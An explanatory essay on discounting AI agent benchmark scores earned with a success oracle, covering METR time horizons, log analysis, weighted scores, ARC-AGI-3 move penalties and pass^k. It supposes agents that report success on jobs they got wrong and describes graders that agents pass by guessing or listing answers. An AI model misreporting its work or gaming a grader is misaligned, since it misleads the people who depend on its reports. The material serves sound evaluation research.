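Errors in the human times also affect the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in those times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more dependable than the horizons themselves, which Naam's ratio compares.

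METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) similarly warns that the results grew more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models came to solve most of the older tasks. Correcting one mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A ratio of times is also a misleading measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. The internal horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall within this flat range. If the same holds for OpenAI's tasks, a small improvement could raise its 80% horizon from 12 minutes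 to 30 and reduce the ratio from 133 to 53.

The controlled experiments with and without an oracle help check how much of the ratio oracle access could explain. If losing the oracle shrank an agent's horizon 33-fold, its success rate on tasks it had completed 80% of the time would fall to 11% with a slope of 1, or to 33% with a slope of 0.6. Those are losses of 69 and 47 percentage points. The measured losses for recent models range from about 2 to 16 points. A 16-point loss, from 80% to 64%, would correspond to the horizon shrinking by a factor of 2.3 to 3.9.

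Those experiments mostly used fairly short tasks, and the loss could be greater on long ones, where an uncaught early mistake spoils later steps. Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 requests show this risk, but there too, telling agents about each failure raised the share of chains they completed by only 8 points on average. To produce Naam's ratio by itself, an oracle effect would have to be far larger than any that researchers have measured in current agents.

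### Skills that training has favored

As critics of METR's measure argue, agents may do better on checkable tasks because developers have trained them on so many of these tasks. If so, agents would do worse on other work even with an oracle.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on these subjects, where a program can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, a set-up that recent training has neglected. Epoch AI cautions that it could have missed an acceleration there because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived.

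Checkable tasks usually also have clear specifications, and developers can usually train on them, so it is hard to tell why agents do well on them. METR faced this problem when agents did better on MirrorCode, another set of coding tasks, than on its own suite. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports METR's guess that this was because MirrorCode has precise, checkable specifications, because companies were already training on similar tasks, or both. Users could get better work from an agent by writing better specifications if the first explanation is right, but would need a new model if the second is.

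An experiment that gave agents verdicts on open-ended work could show whether the gap comes from the lack of an oracle or from training. The verdicts should close most of the gap if the missing oracle is the cause, but help only a little if training is. Park and Choi took a first step with a small pilot in which simulated users decided which of an agent's changes to keep. The agent's work improved with the verdicts, but the pilot had no comparable checkable task, so it couldn't show how much of a gap remained.

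Training could also close the gap. In its August 2025 study, METR raised the possibility that language models, rather than automatic tests, could judge and reward work on messier tasks. The agents it studied were already making decent but incomplete progress on documentation and code quality, so their ability in these areas might grow as fast as their ability to pass tests while still lagging behind it. The jump in the Remote Labor Index is consistent with this, though its cause can't be determined from the index.

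Horizons differ greatly between domains, as well as between checkable and other work. When METR looked at other domains, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A factor of 33 between a software benchmark and a research company's daily jobs would be unremarkable on that scale. Predicting how well an agent will do at a particular kind of work therefore requires at least a few results from that work, because even a blind score in software can't establish the agent's level of performance elsewhere.

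## How to discount a score for work without a checker

People deciding whether to use an agent usually have a published score but can't rerun the benchmark. If the agent earned that score with a success oracle, they can correct it roughly by finding out which of their own tasks come with a check, estimating how well the agent does with and without one, and averaging the two estimates, weighted by the share of their tasks of each kind. This procedure is an illustration, not an established method. Nobody has tested its predictions against real work, and it corrects only for the oracle.

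Suppose a company wants to give an agent 100 software jobs a month. One job is to make a slow sales report run in under ten seconds without changing its contents. A script can check this by timing the report and comparing its contents with the old version's. Another job is to make the booking page less confusing, which no script can check.

### What checks the real work offers

The first step is to list the checks the agent could use on each job and find out how accurate each one is, what it costs, how long it takes and how many times the agent can use it. A real check can be worse than a benchmark's oracle in any of these ways. Tests that pass some wrong answers limit what retries can achieve, and a colleague's review costs paid time. If a full test run takes all night, an agent with a week to finish gets about seven results instead of hundreds. Some checks work only once. For example, if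 an agent learns from a complaint that it deleted the wrong customer's records, it may not be able to undo the mistake and try again.

If the real check is as good as the benchmark's in all four respects, as it is for the sales report, the score needs no discount for the oracle. If the check is equally accurate but slow, the relevant figure is the agent's success rate within the seven or so calls it will have time for. If the check is less accurate, the oracle score is only an upper limit, and the company needs a score measured with a similarly weak check.

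### Three scores on the same tasks

Step two is to obtain the same model's oracle, self-checked and blind scores on the same tasks. Few benchmarks publish all three, but *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) shows how to measure them. In the paper, agents write control software for devices such as a tank that must fill and drain safely. The software runs on an emulated chip that exchanges signals with a simulation of the device.

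Agents attempt the same five tasks under four rules. Under the first, they write the program in one go, which gives a blind score. Under the second, they can test it with the tools provided and decide when to submit, which gives a self-checked score. Under the third, they also get a pass or fail result from the hidden tests, and under the fourth, they get a detailed account of what went wrong in those tests.

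Two features of this design are worth copying. Agents that check their own work keep the build tools, test tools and simulator, because an engineer would have them too. Every hidden test must also match a requirement in the written task, so the oracle can't help just by revealing something the task left out. But the experiment is too small to measure the oracle's effect precisely, because each model made only 15 runs under each rule. A 50% success rate from 15 independent runs has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

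Repeated runs matter because agents are erratic. When Wiedmann and colleagues reran identical set-ups, 42% finished in some runs but not in others. They found that reliable comparisons take about five runs per set-up.

A reader who has only the oracle score may be able to estimate a range for the agent's score without an oracle from its logs, the step-by-step records of its runs. Suppose an agent with an oracle solved 80 of 100 tasks, and the logs show that 45 of its first submissions were right. Without an oracle, a user could accept the first submission, so the agent should solve at least about 45 tasks. It is unlikely to solve more than 80.

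Reading the transcripts more closely can narrow this range. If the agent's own test failed just after it submitted a wrong answer, it would probably have found the mistake without the oracle. If it changed its approach only after reading "incorrect", its later success probably depended on the oracle's verdict.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how to make such readings reliable. The evaluator decides what the analysis should establish, makes sure the logs contain everything needed, and writes a rubric for classifying the agent's behavior. A language model can then apply the rubric to thousands of logs, but people should label a separate sample to test the model's accuracy. Finally, the evaluator measures how often each behavior coincides with success. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) applies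 a similar process to Cybench to check whether the evaluation worked as intended.

Log analysis can raise a score as well as lower it. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Excluding those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Discounting the original average for oracle access would have lowered a figure that was already much too low.

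Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied self-checking in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, using logs from a large set of standardized agent runs. On three benchmarks, agents that used tools to verify a candidate answer were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Verifying may not have caused the success, because easier tasks may also have answers that are easier to verify. But if an agent rarely verifies anything, its self-checked score is probably close to its blind score.

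### The weighted score

Step three combines the scores according to the share of real work, w, that has a check as good as the oracle:

expected success rate = w × oracle score + (1 − w) × self-checked score

Suppose the agent's oracle score is 0.80, its self-checked score is 0.50, and 30 of the company's 100 jobs have a good check. The expected success rate is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50, or 0.59. For jobs where the agent gets one try and can't test its work, the blind score should replace the self-checked score.

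The right weights depend on what the company wants to predict. Weighting by number of jobs estimates the share of jobs the agent will complete. If the company instead wants to predict the share of work hours, and the 30 checkable jobs are short and make up only 10% of the hours, the estimate falls to 0.53.

The calculation assumes that the benchmark resembles the company's work and, above all, that jobs with and without a check are otherwise alike. They probably aren't, because jobs without a check tend to have vaguer goals and stricter judges, and developers have trained agents less on them. The estimate of 0.59 is more likely to be too high than too low. If the agent's success rate on the unchecked jobs were 0.30 instead of 0.50, the overall rate would be 0.45.

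### Errors that nobody notices

A success rate doesn't show how many failures the company will know about. Suppose that, on jobs without a check, the agent reports success 90% of the time and does the job correctly 50% of the time. If it reports success on every job it does correctly, 44% of its success reports are wrong (40 of every 90).

On the checkable jobs, the company finds out about every failure. The full month looks like this:

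| | Checkable jobs | Other jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done correctly | 24 | 35 | 59 |
| Wrong, but reported as done | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Known failures | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Whether the agent is worth using depends on how much harm the 28 unnoticed errors do. Suppose that each one does twice as much harm as a correct job does good, and that known failures do no harm. The agent's work is then worth 59 − 56, or three correct jobs. The company would do better giving the agent only the 30 checkable jobs, which are worth 24 correct jobs. The other 70 are worth delegating only if an unnoticed error does less than 1.25 times as much harm as a correct job does good.

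An agent with the same success rate but more accurate reports would be far more useful. If it reported success on 60% of the unchecked jobs and was still right on 50%, only one in six of those reports would be wrong. Delegating those jobs would then be worthwhile as long as an error did less than five times as much harm as a correct job did good. Benchmark scores usually hide this difference. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details.

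### Why a time horizon needs a new fit

The evaluator should adjust the success rate at each task length and then fit the success curve again. Dividing the agent's time horizon by the ratio of the two success rates, 0.80 to 0.59, would be wrong, because the effect of a lower success rate on the horizon depends on the whole curve.

In this invented example, the agent loses a larger share of its successes on longer tasks, as it might if uncaught mistakes spoiled later steps:

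| Task length | Success rate with an oracle | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 5% |

With equal numbers of tasks at each length, the new fit lowers the 50% horizon from 4 hours to about 2 hours and 20 minutes, a factor of 1.7. It lowers the 80% horizon from 1 hour to about 52 minutes, a factor of only 1.2, so no single divisor corrects both horizons even for this one agent.

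A constant correction is even less likely to work across several agents, because rankings changed both when Chen repaired a faulty grader and when Wiedmann and colleagues' oracle was removed.

### What benchmark designers can report

Readers could do much of this discounting themselves if benchmarks published the necessary figures. The most useful would be the number of oracle calls in each run and the success rate after one call, two calls and so on. A company whose real check allows seven tries could then use the success rate after seven calls.

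Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers some related problems, with sections on whether tasks test the intended ability, whether the grader recognizes success, and whether designers report the benchmark's weaknesses. Designers should keep reference answers out of the agent's reach, make answers too complex to guess, and stop agents from passing by listing every possible answer. They should also test a trivial agent on the benchmark. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the right response to an impossible request was to leave the database unchanged.

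Zhu and colleagues found reporting problems in all ten benchmarks they assessed. They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One grader had counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command had not run, which inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. The checklist has no item on how often an agent may consult the grader, which would be a sensible addition.

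Benchmark designers can also limit the number of oracle calls or deduct points for each one. A limit is simple and reduces both guessing and the leakage of answers, especially if the oracle reports only substantial improvements, as Blum and Hardt's Ladder does. But the agent can use every call up to the limit without considering whether it needs one. If each call lowers the score, the agent has to decide whether the verdict is worth the lost points, which brings back some of the judgment that an oracle removes.

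The discount can reflect how much human time each check would take in practice. If a job would take a person 20 minutes and each review takes 3.5 minutes, an agent that succeeds on its first submission saves 16.5 minutes of human time, while one that succeeds on its fourth saves only 6. A benchmark could report these savings instead of giving both agents full marks.

A final test on fresh data catches answers that fit only the oracle's cases, such as copied labels. But the agent still didn't earn the score without a checker, because it used the oracle to find out which of its methods worked.

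### Charging for moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has the best-developed system for charging agents for their attempts. Its designers wanted to penalize brute force, so an agent that tries many moves blindly scores lower than one that quickly works out the rules. Each completed level earns

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of moves the agent made and h is the human baseline. To set the baseline, the designers rank the first-time players who finished the level by how few moves they needed, and take the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. If h is 10, an agent that takes 10 moves scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%.

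*ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio because otherwise an agent that needed twice as many moves as a person would still get half marks. Squaring also means that an agent stopped at five times the human number of moves loses little, since it could have earned at most 4% after that. The cap of 1.15 prevents an agent from using a shortcut on one level to make up for poor play on others. The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the version above.

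Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, level one has a weight of 1 and level five has a weight of 5. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, an agent that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficient it was. The overall score is the average across games. The designers also had a program play at random for up to a million steps to make sure that luck couldn't beat any level after the introductory one.

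Penalties like these depend heavily on the human baseline. ARC Prize changed its baseline from the second-best player to the median one. If those players took 8 and 12 moves, an agent that took 16 would score 25% under the old baseline and 56% under the new one. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

The same rule could apply to oracle calls in other benchmarks. Suppose an agent scored 1/n² for succeeding on its nth submission, and each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success. With ten attempts, its expected score would be about 0.27, compared with 0.89 without the discount and 0.20 for a single attempt without the oracle. The discount removes most of the gain from retrying, which is appropriate if verdicts are scarce in real work but too harsh if they are easy to get.

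The test does not penalize reasoning, which fits its aim, because an agent can plan moves without trying them only if it has worked out how the game behaves. The official leaderboard shows the cost of each run separately.

### Requiring success every time

Another option is to report pass^k, which credits an agent only if it is right on every attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows how much this can change a score. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Models answered each question six times, each time in a single turn without tools.

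The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Each family of questions had four variants, and the models tried each variant four times. If one right answer out of these 16 was enough to pass a family, all five models scored 100%. If all 16 had to be right, they averaged 86%. The stricter rule also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind under the stricter rule.

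The models were still more consistent than they would have been if their mistakes were random. With random mistakes, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of families. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on certain questions. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A good oracle would help most with questions that a model sometimes gets right, because another attempt may well succeed.

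Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the models would probably be more consistent on ordinary questions. People aren't perfectly consistent either. When four people tried the original question in each family, all four got it right in only 63% of families. A benchmark that requires agents to be perfect should also report how people do under the same rule. The questions also don't test agents directly, and an agent on a long job has more chances both to make mistakes and to correct them.

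### Cost and the risk of understating agents

Testing an agent under several rules is expensive. Measuring the difference between an oracle score of 0.80 and a self-checked score of 0.50 to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,750 independent runs under each rule. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, the comparison would cost about $6,400. Using the same tasks under both rules usually reduces the number of runs needed.

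Costs vary widely around that average. Evaluating a model once cost about $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive. Kapoor and colleagues left one model out of the most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Today's longer tasks can cost far more per run. Where a full comparison is too expensive, an evaluator can test a random sample of tasks without the oracle, or study existing logs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators often learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs.

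Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in use, not merely record that it succeeded once. This is their reply to a more fundamental objection, that only results matter, so an agent that succeeds with an oracle has still succeeded. The objection holds for the sales report, where the user has the same check and can get the same result, but not for the booking page, where nobody can supply the verdict that made the agent's success possible.

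Discounting can also make agents look weaker than they are. McFadyen and colleagues say that testing a model with one submission and little computing time is like "evaluating a human expert under severe time pressure". They recommend publishing results over a wide range of computing budgets and stating the rules on feedback. Discounts are riskiest in safety testing, because an attacker may have a checker.

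The share of checkable work isn't fixed either. If the company wrote reliable checks for another 30 of its jobs, the expected success rate would rise from 0.59 to 0.68. By this estimate, each new check adds 0.3 correct jobs a month and also ensures that someone notices when the agent fails. The company can compare these benefits with the effort of writing the check.
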